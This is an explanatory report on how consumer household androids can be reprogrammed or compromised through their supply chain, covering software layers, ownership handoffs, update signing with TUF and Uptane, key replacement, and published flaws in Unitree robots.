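# Reprogramming and supply-chain compromise of consumer androids

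## What changes hands when a household robot is handed over

A household android is a humanoid robot that companies sell or rent out for use in homes. Its software determines how it moves, how it responds to what its cameras detect and whose commands it accepts. Several companies usually write that software, and even more parties handle the robot itself, including parts suppliers, the manufacturer and perhaps a rental firm, a repairer or a second owner. Many of them can change the software, which is called reprogramming. A supply-chain compromise is a change introduced through one of the parties that build, deliver or service a product, so the user receives the product already altered.

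A fleet is all the units that get their software from the same source, whoever owns them. The operator is the party that runs units after delivery, such as a rental company, a care provider or a service firm. A handoff is any point at which a unit, its software or the authority to change that software passes from one party to another. Authority can pass without anyone touching the robot. Altered behaviour is any behaviour that differs from that of the software release the responsible party approved, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

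As of late 2026, no one has publicly documented a handoff that changed how a fleet of household androids behaves, partly because hardly any such fleets exist.

### What homes could buy or rent in late 2026

Most humanoids shipped go somewhere other than homes. More than 60% of shipments in the first half of this year were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in Hindustan Times. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimated worldwide shipments at 16,500 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). Almost all the machines shipping this year come from China.

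The nearest thing to a household android on the market is NEO, from the Californian company 1X. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced pre-orders at $20,000, with delivery in 2026, or $499 a month, with later delivery. The monthly plan is a rental, and the customer pays until the robot goes back, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. In *NEO Factory* (30 April 2026), 1X reported 10,000 bookings in five days and a plant able to build that many robots a year, and said that its own employees would get the early ones. Bookings required a refundable $200 deposit, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, which expects some American customers to receive a robot before the year ends and other countries to wait until at least 2027. There still seems to be no public confirmation that a paying household has received one.

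NEO is built to allow remote human operation. When the robot lacks a skill, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee in the United States who watches through the head cameras and moves the body with a virtual-reality headset. According to SMARTmania, the expert can connect only after the owner schedules a session and then admits them by voice or phone, and light rings at the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. Owners can also control the robot themselves from anywhere, using the app and a headset. 1X trains its model on the expert sessions but promises that owners can refuse this use of their data. It is unclear how much NEO will be able to do unaided. In one of the first press tests, a person controlled every movement, and fetching a bottle of water took over a minute.

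Figure and Tesla are still testing or planning household use of their robots. *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that Figure had built a thousand humanoids and was using many of them in its own research, but does not disclose how many work elsewhere. Another iXBT article, *Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор* (2026), reported that Tesla was building hundreds of Optimus robots a week and selling none to outside customers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects Optimus to wash dishes and take out the rubbish within 12 to 18 months.

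A NEO customer could afford a humanoid from Unitree, in China. The average price of the company's humanoids fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000) in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Few humanoids of any make do housework, though. Xpeng's co-president expects its Iron robot to do household chores in "one or two years", according to TechRadar's *Xpeng’s ‘human-like’ robot will hit homes in ‘one to two years’*, and Realbotix is taking reservations for 25 full-body companion robots due in the second half of 2027.

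The clearest example of a humanoid working in customers' homes is a cleaning service run by Tau Robotics in San Francisco. The company brings the robot and charges $60 an hour, according to Hindustan Times. Customers never own the robot, so they have little say over its software.

### The layers of an android's software

*SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), divides a humanoid into seven layers by function, from the physical body through sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making and applications to the social interface. Sorting the software by who wrote it is more useful for following a handoff, because whoever takes over a unit typically replaces some files and leaves others alone.

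| Layer | Who normally writes it | Who else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | Supplier of the computer module, with changes by the manufacturer | Anyone with the key that approves start-up code; a repairer who swaps the board |
| Operating system | Open-source projects and the module supplier; the manufacturer assembles the result | Anyone with administrator access |
| Motor-controller firmware | Motor supplier, or the manufacturer if it builds its own | A repairer who fits a new joint; anyone with the supplier's service tool |
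| Calibration and settings | The factory, separately for each unit | Repairer, operator and, for some settings, the household |
| Policy | The manufacturer's AI team, sometimes starting from another company's model | An operator that installs its own |
| Saved user programs | Household or operator | Anyone who can log in to the account |
| Cloud services | Manufacturer or operator | AI companies and hosting firms behind the service |
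| Credentials | Manufacturer at the factory, then operator and household at set-up | Whoever administers the accounts |

Start-up code is the first code a processor runs after power-on, and it loads everything else. 1X makes its own motors and batteries, but the main computer in its NEO robot is a Jetson Thor module from the chip company NVIDIA, so the start-up code probably originates with an outside supplier. Someone who alters this code can alter everything loaded after it and make the robot misreport what it has loaded. The usual protection is secure boot, in which each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next before running it.

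The next layer up is the operating system, in most cases Linux, together with ROS (the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a set of tools for passing messages between a robot's programs). Camera images travel as messages in one direction and joint commands in the other. A program that can insert its own commands among these messages can move an arm without changing any file the manufacturer approved.

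Each joint has a small controller with its own firmware, the software stored on the controller that starts and runs it. The controller receives a target, such as a joint angle, compares it with the measured angle and adjusts the motor current, commonly a thousand times a second or more. The firmware often limits speed and force as well. If someone raises a force limit, the same instruction from the higher-level software can produce a harder grip.

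No two joints leave the factory identical, so each robot stores calibration corrections for its own joints. These corrections are easy to get wrong. If the stored zero position of a shoulder is off by 2 degrees and the hand is 0.6 metres from the shoulder, the hand lands 0.6 × sin 2° ≈ 0.02 metres from its target. An error of two centimetres is enough to miss the handle of a cup or catch the fingers of the person holding it.

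The policy is the learned model that turns camera images, instructions and joint readings into movements. It is a very large file of numbers, and nobody can tell what the robot will do by reading them. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) describes an extreme example involving Figure 02, the first of the company's robots that it showed doing household chores. To retire the fleet, engineers used simulation to train a new policy that made the robots jump into a bucket of molten steel.

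Saved user programs include chore schedules and whatever a robot stores from earlier conversations. Cloud services can change a robot's behaviour without changing any file on it. Realbotix's robots, for example, need a monthly app subscription to operate and can connect to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so an AI company's decision about its own model can change how the robot talks. Credentials are the passwords, keys and account links that determine who may give commands or install software. If an operator takes delivery of a robot and leaves the old credentials in place, whoever holds them may still be able to do both.

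### The handoffs, from parts to bankruptcy

The supply chain begins before the robot is assembled, because computer modules, motor controllers and sensors arrive at the factory with firmware already installed. A manufacturer can rely less on suppliers by making more parts itself. 1X claims to design and build NEO's motors, motor electronics, batteries and sensors, to work inside its suppliers' plants for the rest, and to trace every build down to the individual component and torque value. This is the company's own account, and it covers only parts. Software provenance, a checkable record of the ingredients, authors and process behind a program, has to be established separately.

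Next, the manufacturer delivers the robots to an operator. The operator also receives some authority over them, such as administrator accounts and perhaps the right to install its own policy. The manufacturer usually keeps some authority too, because someone has to keep supplying security fixes. Under NEO's rental plan, 1X is both manufacturer and operator, so this handoff doesn't occur.

The household comes next, with the fewest rights of anyone so far. It can give commands, save routines, mark rooms as off limits and give a remote expert access. Software continues to be transferred after delivery. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every update, so each update is another handoff, which may require nothing from the household except leaving the robot plugged in.

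When a robot needs repair, the household hands it back. A technician opens the unit, uses a service mode that the household never sees, and installs parts that have their own firmware and need calibration. Rental units also go back permanently at the end of a contract. If the company rents one out again, the next household gets whatever the reset failed to erase, which could be a saved routine or the previous renter's login.

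Household robots will probably be resold eventually, but manufacturers are limiting resale for now. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid the buyer to resell it, though the final terms of sale, which customers see only at purchase, may differ. Figure melted its old robots to protect proprietary hardware. Owners could still sell their robots privately despite a contractual ban, and the buyer could end up with a robot that can still be controlled from the seller's account.

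The last handoff is the sale or failure of a company. 1X's terms let the company "freely assign or transfer" its rights, while the customer needs written consent to do the same. Whoever buys a manufacturer can acquire the signing keys, the update servers and the remote-operation service in one transaction, and with them control over every robot in use. In an insolvency, an administrator might sell the keys to one party and the servers to another, or nobody might pay for the servers, leaving the robots in people's homes with no further updates or cloud services.

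### A fleet of one thousand

A hypothetical manufacturer delivers 1,000 androids to a rental company. The rental company replaces the manufacturer's policy with its own policy for laundry, dishes and tidying, and connects the robots to its own accounts. The manufacturer still supplies the operating system and motor firmware, and each household saves its own routines. An order of this size is realistic. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), the American manufacturer Agility Robotics has an order for 1,000 robots from a single related party, for shipment in 2027.

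Three parties can now change what any one unit does, and none of them knows everything that affects its behavior. For example, the rental company might test its policy with one version of the motor firmware, and the manufacturer might then adjust a force limit in the next version. The robot's grip would change even though both companies released exactly what they intended.

A mistake in the policy package affects a thousand homes, while a repairer's mistake affects one. Rare faults are also much harder to notice on one robot than across the fleet. If an altered policy fails once in 10,000 tasks and each robot does ten tasks a day, a fleet of 1,000 would average one failure a day, but a tester with a single robot would wait an average of 1,000 days for the first.

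### Hashes, encryption and signatures

New software reaches the thousand units in an update package, a file that contains the software and instructions for installing it. Each unit needs a way to check that the package comes from the rental company.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing one bit of the file yields a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint. If the rental company publishes the hash of its policy, a unit can compute the hash of the file it received and compare it with the published one. But computing a hash takes no secret, so anyone who can replace both the file and the published hash can make the substituted file pass the check.

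Encryption with a shared key hides a file's contents. The sender scrambles the package *m* with a key *k* to get *c* = E(*k*, *m*), and the unit uses the same key to recover *m* = D(*k*, *c*). All 1,000 units must hold *k* to open their updates, so anyone who extracts it from one robot can encrypt a package that the other 999 will open normally. A former employee or supplier who once had a copy can do the same. Successful decryption shows, at best, that the package came from somebody with the key. Often it doesn't show even that, because with plain encryption an outsider can sometimes alter the scrambled file and the unit will decrypt the altered version without any warning. A message authentication code, a check value that depends on the shared key, would expose that kind of change, but a dishonest key holder can compute a valid code as easily as the rental company can.

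To sign software digitally, the rental company keeps a private key *sk* and puts the matching public key *pk* into every unit. To approve a package *m*, it computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where H is the hash. The unit runs Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed that exact package. Someone who takes a robot apart can find *pk* but cannot use it to make signatures. Manufacturers often also encrypt a valuable policy to hide it from competitors, and a reader of a product sheet can easily mistake encryption for signing.

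A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key to approve the file, but not whether a thief has copied the key, whether its holder is still the right company, or whether the file suits this particular robot. The check also depends on the copy of *pk* inside the unit, since whoever can replace it chooses whose software the unit accepts. For the rental fleet, a proper handoff therefore means deciding whose public keys belong in the robots, and for which layers. The manufacturer's might cover the firmware and the rental company's the policy.

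### Tampering, retained control and honest error

Altered behaviour has three broad causes. In deliberate tampering, someone changes the software to make the unit do things the responsible party has not approved. In retained control, a party that should have given up access after a handoff still has it, and the unit's behaviour may stay the same for years until that party uses the access. In honest error, authorised people install genuine software or settings that are wrong for the unit. The causes can combine, as when a company forgets to revoke a supplier's access and a thief later finds it.

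The evidence on tampering is mainly demonstrations, including flaws that researchers have shown on Unitree's robots. Surve and colleagues identified 39 attacks and 35 defences in 89 studies, and knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids when they wrote. They review experiments in which altered firmware and parameters defeated basic safety properties of industrial robot controllers, and supply-chain attacks on the kind of model that directs robot arms. They also scored the security maturity of three real humanoids, and the results ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. That wide spread depends on how the scoring weighs each risk, and none of the three robots is made for housework. These studies give good reason to think that tampering would work, but almost no idea of how often anyone will try it.

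Companies disclose much of the control they keep over a household robot after handover in their contracts and product pages. 1X's, for example, cover remote experts, updates and the company's right to transfer its side of the agreement. These powers have legitimate uses, and the documents can show only that they exist. The closest evidence of what happens when a company misuses or loses such powers comes from other connected consumer devices.

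Honest error is probably the best documented of the three, because companies that ship a faulty update to cars or home devices often have to announce a recall or a correction. It will be harder to spot in androids, whose policies often fail even when nobody has altered them. Figure's androids succeeded in 56% of attempts in its September 2026 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*. A household that sees its robot drop a towel cannot tell whether the cause is a tampered policy, a bad calibration or a routine failure.

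## How a robot decides whether an update is genuine

At least until early 2026, Unitree's robots could not distinguish the company's updates from anyone else's. Andreas Makris, a security researcher, found the flaw, and the Texas group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) made it public that February in an advisory, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). The title is the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

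### Packages that anyone could make

Unitree encrypted each update package with a shared-key cipher and added an MD5 checksum, a fingerprint made with an old hash function. A robot works out the key from information in the package and in the update program stored on every robot, so Makris could work it out too. Anyone with the key can alter a genuine package, re-encrypt it and add a new checksum, and the robot will install it. A better hash than MD5 wouldn't have helped, because anyone can compute a hash without a secret. Older firmware for Unitree's Go1 robot dog, in versions up to May 2022, relied on MD5 checksums alone, without encryption, according to *CVE-2025-45467 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

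AHA! scored the new flaw 7.8 out of 10. An altered package can replace the robot's entire operating system, ruining the robot or installing a backdoor (a hidden way to control it) that survives later updates. The score isn't higher partly because it assumes a local attacker and a user who takes part in the installation. AHA! also knew of no public way to slip a package into the update process without the owner's knowledge. That limits remote attacks, but it matters much less when the robot changes hands, because a repairer or reseller already has the robot and installs software as part of the job, and the next owner has no reason to be suspicious.

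It is less clear which robots have the flaw. AHA! believed it affected everything Unitree was selling. The NVD entry repeats this but lists only Go1 and Go2 robot dogs as affected products. The humanoids probably use the same kind of package, though neither source describes testing a humanoid.

AHA! chose not to contact Unitree before publication, citing the company's past hostility to people who report flaws, so Unitree had no chance to fix the packages first. But Olivier Laflamme, who found different flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid, has since praised the security team's quick response and earned $6,700 in rewards, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

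There is no public sign that Unitree has changed the package format since February. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22294 · Unitree · Unitree Go2* (2026) listed no fix when it was last updated in March. Unitree released new G1 firmware on 1 September to fix other flaws, which Laflamme had found, but he hadn't checked whether it worked. A day later, Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reported that the company still hadn't said which public versions contained the fixes. None of this coverage mentions signatures. Unitree may have added them without announcing it, and an outsider would have to examine a recent package to find out.

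### What a signature would fix

AHA! suggested digital signatures as a remedy. People could still open Unitree's packages, but they couldn't sign an altered one without the company's private key, so a robot that checks signatures would reject it. The US National Security Agency warns in slides on firmware signing that without this check, an attacker anywhere in the supply chain could swap in malicious code unnoticed.

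A manufacturer's signature on an old release stays valid after a newer one comes out. Suppose release 41 of a rental fleet's software has a flaw that lets strangers take control, and release 42 removes it. An attacker can still send release 41 to a robot, and it will pass the signature check because the manufacturer did sign it. The usual defence is for each robot to store the number of the newest release it has installed and refuse anything lower. A factory reset must not erase that number, or someone could reinstall release 41 on a returned robot before the next household gets it.

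This defence helps only if manufacturers fix their flaws. A public database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, has 255 entries specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that only 127 of them, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software.

Blocking old releases can also hinder repairs. On a distributor's forum, the Go1 owner ranbot, in *[Unitree Go1 edu] Not working after package update* described a robot dog that no longer stood up after an update. The reply advised restoring the old firmware, and searching third-party websites for a copy if there was no backup. This repair would be impossible on a robot that blocks all old releases, while one that cannot check signatures would allow it but might also install whatever the website supplied. Manufacturers can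 avoid both problems by reissuing the old software as a new release, with a new version number and signature.

A stolen signing key is worse than an old release, because the thief can sign their own software for the whole fleet. A signature also doesn't help when the company signs bad software, whether because somebody tampered with it beforehand or because the engineers made a mistake. Some attackers don't need a package, and signed packages would not have stopped Laflamme, who used flaws that gave him full control of the computer that runs the G1's motors and cameras.

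### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification for software updaters that deals with old releases and stolen keys. Work on it began in late 2009 and grew out of research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. Google's operating system Fuchsia uses a modified version of TUF, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

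The Update Framework (TUF) is built on the assumption that someone will eventually steal a key. TUF's *Security* argues that trust should expire unless renewed, and that each party should be able to approve only certain files. TUF therefore splits the job of approving an update among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where its keys belong | Main attack it stops |
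|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline | Continued use of a stolen key after its replacement |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update package | Offline | An altered or substituted package |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline | A mixture of files that never belonged together |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online, for automatic signing | An old set of files presented as the latest |

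Suppose a robot in the rental fleet has release 41 and the rental company has just published release 42. An attacker controls the household's router and can replace any file the robot downloads. Under TUF the robot checks the following, in order:

1. The robot begins with the root file that the factory installed and downloads any newer versions one at a time. Each new version needs enough signatures from the keys in the previous one. If the latest version has expired, the update stops.
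2. The robot downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date. If the version number hasn't changed, there is nothing new to install. If it has gone down, someone is replaying an old file.
3. The snapshot file has to match the hash in the timestamp file and carry a valid signature. No targets file in its list may have a lower version number than before, and none may have disappeared.
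4. The targets file has to match the snapshot file and carry enough signatures of its own. In it the robot finds the entry for release 42.
5. The robot downloads the package, up to the listed size, and compares its hash with the listed one. The size limit stops an attacker from filling the robot's storage with an endless download.

Only after the last check does the installer get access to the package.

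TUF assigns version numbers to the signed lists, not to the packages, so a company can publish a new list that points back to an older package. This would have solved the Go1 owner's problem. The attacker at the router can't do this without the targets keys.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to sit on a server that signs a fresh file at regular intervals. A thief with only this key can keep signing new timestamps for a snapshot that the robot already has, which hides release 42 until that snapshot expires. The thief would need other keys as well to get different software onto the robot.

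An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and The Update Framework (TUF) only ensures that the robot detects the problem. The specification leaves the response to whoever builds the updater. The choice is hard for a household robot because the attack looks just like a broken internet connection. If the robot refuses to work, it may strand someone who depends on it, but if it carries on indefinitely, the attacker can keep it on flawed software. A reasonable compromise would be to warn the household and keep running the current release for a limited time. The robot also needs a clock that outsiders can't set back, because otherwise an attacker could keep old update metadata from expiring.

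None of this helps once an intruder controls the robot. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Makris explained that an intruder using another flaw, in the robots' Bluetooth set-up, could turn off firmware updates without the user knowing, and could also turn off an expiry warning.

### From the download to the installation

TUF does not cover the package's format or installation, so the robot still has to confirm that genuine software is meant for its hardware. Unitree has left part of this to the customer. Its *Download Center* tells Go1 owners to look up the hardware version in the app and to check the colour of the power port, which is black on one version and green or blue on another.

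A manifest, a short machine-readable document that accompanies the firmware and describes it, can automate this check. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) sets out what a manifest has to contain for small connected devices. An android's manifest could list the joint controllers that the release supports and the firmware versions they need. The manufacturer has to sign this list too, because otherwise an attacker could attach a false description to a genuine package.

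Before installing an update, the robot should be sitting or docked, with enough charge to finish and nothing in its hands. It should write the new release to a spare area of storage and keep the old one until the new one has started properly. It also has to install the exact copy it checked, since an attacker could otherwise swap the file between the check and the installation. At the next start-up, secure boot checks the signatures again.

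### Five keys, three signatures

TUF lets a company require several signatures for one file, and the number required is called the threshold. For example, five employees might each hold a key, and any three of them could approve a release by signing it. The robot counts each key only once, so one employee cannot approve a release by signing three times.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen over some period and the thefts are independent. There are ten ways to pick three stolen keys from five, five ways to pick four, and one way to lose them all. The chance that a thief gets at least three is therefore

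10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. With a single key it would be 5%, about 43 times as high.

Requiring all five signatures would make theft almost irrelevant, but the company could no longer approve updates if an employee lost a single key. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With a threshold of three, the company can lose two keys and still approve updates.

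The 0.12% is probably too low, because the thefts are unlikely to be independent. The five employees may work in the same building, use the same brand of security device and rely on the same administrator. If there is a 1% chance that a single event, such as a flaw in that device, exposes all five keys, the total risk rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0111, or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the original estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared weakness, so adding a sixth or seventh key of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Spreading the keys across different devices, locations and employers would reduce it more.

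A signature threshold also does little against deception. If all five employees approve whatever the build system shows them, an attacker who controls that system can get a malicious update signed without stealing any keys.

The root role should have the highest threshold and the most careful protection. A company that loses control of fewer root keys than the threshold can replace them with an ordinary update. If a thief has enough keys to meet the threshold, the TUF specification advises assuming that the affected machines already contain malware, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

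### How Uptane divides authority over a car

Uptane adapts TUF to cars. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that run software from different suppliers. An android is similar, with a main computer and a controller in each joint. TUF alone can verify that a brake controller's new software is genuine, but carmakers also need to control which car gets which version, which depends on the model, the parts fitted and the software already installed.

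Uptane therefore uses two sources of signed information, an image repository and a director repository. The image repository lists all the approved images, which are software files for ECUs. Its keys can stay offline because the list changes only when there is a new release. The director repository assigns images to each car, and its keys must be online because it has to respond to cars individually. The car's main update computer installs an image only if the two repositories agree on it.

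This limits the damage from a break-in. An intruder who takes over the director can assign a car only images that the image repository has approved. One who steals the image repository's keys can approve a malicious image, but no car will install it until the director assigns it. The Uptane standard notes in its definition of roles that the theft of one key therefore does not necessarily compromise the whole system.

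The intruder at the director can still withhold updates or assign genuine images that don't work together. Under the Uptane standard, each car sends the director a list of the images running on all its ECUs to help it choose the right ones. The weakest ECUs may lack the memory or speed for all the checks. Uptane lets them verify only the director's signature and rely on the main update computer for the rest, so they are easier to attack if that computer is compromised. An android manufacturer would also have to choose between full and partial checks for the robot's joint controllers.

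### Dividing authority over the rental fleet

No manufacturer of household androids is publicly known to use Uptane, but its design could be applied to the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 units. The manufacturer would run the image repository and vouch for the operating system and motor firmware. The rental company would run the director and decide which release each unit gets.

The rental company also writes the policy, which the manufacturer hasn't seen and may not want to vouch for. TUF has a solution for this, called delegation. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, the targets role can authorise another party's keys for some files and not others. The manufacturer could thus allow the rental company to sign policies but not motor firmware. The consequences of a theft would depend on which keys the thief got:

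| Stolen keys | What the thief could install on the fleet |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's image keys | Nothing, unless the rental company assigns it |
| Rental company's director keys | Any release still on the approved list, including combinations nobody has tested |
| Rental company's policy keys | Nothing, unless the director assigns it |
| Both sets of the rental company's keys | A malicious policy, but no new motor firmware |
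| Manufacturer's image keys and the director keys | Anything |

In the fourth row, the rental company both vouches for the policy and assigns it, so a single break-in there could be enough to compromise the policy, which also controls how the robot moves around people. A second signature from the manufacturer or an independent tester would restore the separation of roles, but it would slow down every policy update, and the second signer would need a way to judge the policy.

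The arrangement would help when, as in the earlier example, the manufacturer changes a force limit without knowing which policy the fleet uses. The rental company could keep the old motor firmware until it had tested the new version with its own policy, then assign the two together. It could also update ten units before the other 990. But the arrangement would also let the company postpone an urgent security fix, so the manufacturer might reasonably insist on a deadline in the contract.

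The manufacturer would also have leverage, because it could cancel the delegation at any time by signing a new list without the rental company's keys. The fleet would then accept no further policies from that company. A rental company that depends on its own policy would want a say in this, perhaps through a root threshold that neither company can reach alone, but the two companies might then be unable to approve anything during a dispute.

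### Replacing the keys at a handoff

When the rental company sells its fleet, the buyer needs the authority to update it and the seller should lose that authority. TUF's procedure for replacing root keys is better suited to this than giving the buyer the private keys, since the seller might keep a copy.

The seller and the buyer prepare a new root file that lists only the buyer's keys. If the seller's threshold is two and the buyer's is three, the file needs at least two signatures from the seller's keys and three from the buyer's. The seller's signatures authorise the change, and the buyer's prove that the buyer holds the new keys. After a robot has stored the new file, it stops accepting the seller's keys. In a system with separate repositories, such as Uptane, each repository has its own root file, so the seller and buyer could replace the director's keys and leave the manufacturer's in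 place.

A robot that has been in storage for a year can catch up by downloading each root file it missed. Until then, it still accepts the seller's keys. A dishonest seller could prepare a rival root file with the same version number, and if that file reached the robot first, the robot would continue to trust the seller instead of the buyer. Both files would carry all the signatures TUF requires. The buyer should therefore confirm that every unit has the new root file before treating the handoff as complete. It should also ask the seller to destroy the old keys, though nobody can prove that no copy survives.

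The procedure fails if the seller cannot or will not sign. An insolvent company, for example, may have dismissed the people who held its keys. Someone would then have to replace the root file on each robot by other means, most likely by hand, and could do so only if the manufacturer had provided a way. At half an hour per robot, a fleet of 1,000 would take 500 hours, not counting travel.

The signature algorithm may also need replacing during a robot's lifetime. In December 2026 the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported that the agency's priorities included firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components on which all later checks depend. These may be difficult or impossible to update after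 purchase, and the NSA warned of "costly hardware replacement", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

Household robots are not national security systems, and the NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. But a robot bought in 2027 could still be working in 2037, perhaps with a signature check fixed permanently in one of its chips.

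A newer algorithm may eventually need replacing too. Two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. According to MeriTalk, cryptography experts say the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as used today. In its slides, the NSA favours a different family of algorithms for firmware, one that relies on hash functions. Manufacturers can also prepare for what NIST, the US standards institute, calls crypto agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without disrupting the device. For a robot, this means spare memory and processing power for larger signatures, and as few unchangeable checks as possible.

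### Owners who want to install their own software

Signing locks out hobbyists as well as attackers. The flaw in Unitree's packages allowed anyone with access to a robot, including its owner, to replace its software. Owners may have good reasons to do this, such as fixing a fault the manufacturer ignores, keeping camera images off the company's servers, or keeping the robot in use after the company goes out of business. Independent researchers also need access. Makris found the flaw by examining the update software, which is harder to do when a manufacturer locks its robots completely.

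The case against letting owners install their own software is stronger for an android than for a phone. Faulty software on a phone mostly harms its owner, but a robot with altered force limits could injure a child or a visitor who never agreed to the change. Physical access is also poor evidence of ownership in a home, because a former partner, a carer or a burglar might have enough time alone with the robot to install something.

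Manufacturers could let owners add their own key. Many PCs already let owners choose which keys secure boot accepts, and some phones let them unlock the start-up software after erasing their personal data. A robot could require the owner to sign in and press a button inside the casing, then erase stored logins and keep a light on while it runs unofficial software. The owner's key might cover the policy and saved programs but not the motor firmware, which would keep the manufacturer's limits on speed and force in place. This would satisfy most hobbyists, but not someone trying to repair a joint after the manufacturer has gone out of business.

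The owner's rights depend largely on where the robot stores the owner's key. If the key has only the authority the manufacturer delegates to it, the manufacturer can withdraw that authority with the next update. If the key belongs to the root role, the owner's rights are secure, but few households would keep a root key safe for ten years. If the robot is rented, the rental company is the owner, so the household would not have these rights.

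## Who can still control a unit after it changes hands

Someone other than the new owner may still be able to control a robot that installs only correctly signed updates. The previous owner's phone may still have access, the manufacturer may have a remote connection unknown to the new owner, and on some models a stranger standing nearby could take control. Few of these routes require anyone to touch the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the 255 robot-specific flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database could be exploited over a network, with no login and no action by the user.

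Most of the public evidence concerns one company, Unitree. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security firm Alias Robotics, told IEEE RAS that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Other companies' robots may be no better protected.

### A remote connection in the Go1

Unitree shipped its Go1 robot dog with a program for CloudSail, a commercial service for reaching devices over the internet. The program opens a tunnel, a connection that the robot starts from inside the home. Home routers normally block connections from outside but allow those started by a device inside. Makris and another security researcher, Kevin Finisterre, found the program in the firmware. According to SecurityWeek, Unitree had not documented the program, which started once the robot was online.

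The tunnel gave complete remote control to Unitree and anyone else with the right API key, a password that programs use to identify themselves, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). Makris and Finisterre recovered such a key. With it they could list the connected robots and open tunnels to them, according to CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1*. Every version of the Go1 had the same program.

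Someone who bought a used Go1 could change the Wi-Fi password and link a new phone without affecting the tunnel. The key gave access to Unitree's robots in general, regardless of who owned them.

### UniPwn and the shared keys

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published details of UniPwn, a flaw in how several Unitree robots connect to Wi-Fi. The owner sends the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted these messages, but every robot used the same keys and treated anyone who knew them as authorised. Another mistake let a set-up message run commands with full administrator rights. IEEE RAS listed the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) added the R1 humanoid in *Cybersecurity AI*.

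One flaw could affect so many models because, according to NVD, all of Unitree's robots run firmware descended from the same code, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2.

A shared key is especially bad for resale. A former owner who knows the key can control the robot they sold and every other robot that uses it. The buyer cannot cancel the key for one unit; only the manufacturer can cancel it, by changing the software on every robot that uses it. The researchers also warned that an infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and infect them.

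Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, and the two went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and put the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network until the fixes arrived.

### Telemetry from the G1

Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a G1 humanoid robot, copied its files and monitored its network traffic. He reported in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* that the robot kept permanent connections to outside servers and sent them audio, images, spatial data and joint data without asking the user.

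The shorter audit he wrote with Makris and Finisterre is more careful about what data left the robot. In a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, the G1 sent a report every 300 seconds on its battery, its orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and its running services. The researchers saw sound and video streams inside the robot but could not confirm that it transmitted them.

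Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a report of 4.6 kilobytes sent every 300 seconds, which averages about 123 bits per second. They measured roughly 1.03 million bits per second on the main connection, more than 8,000 times as much, and do not explain the difference. The higher figure might be a short burst, or the connection might carry something besides the reports.

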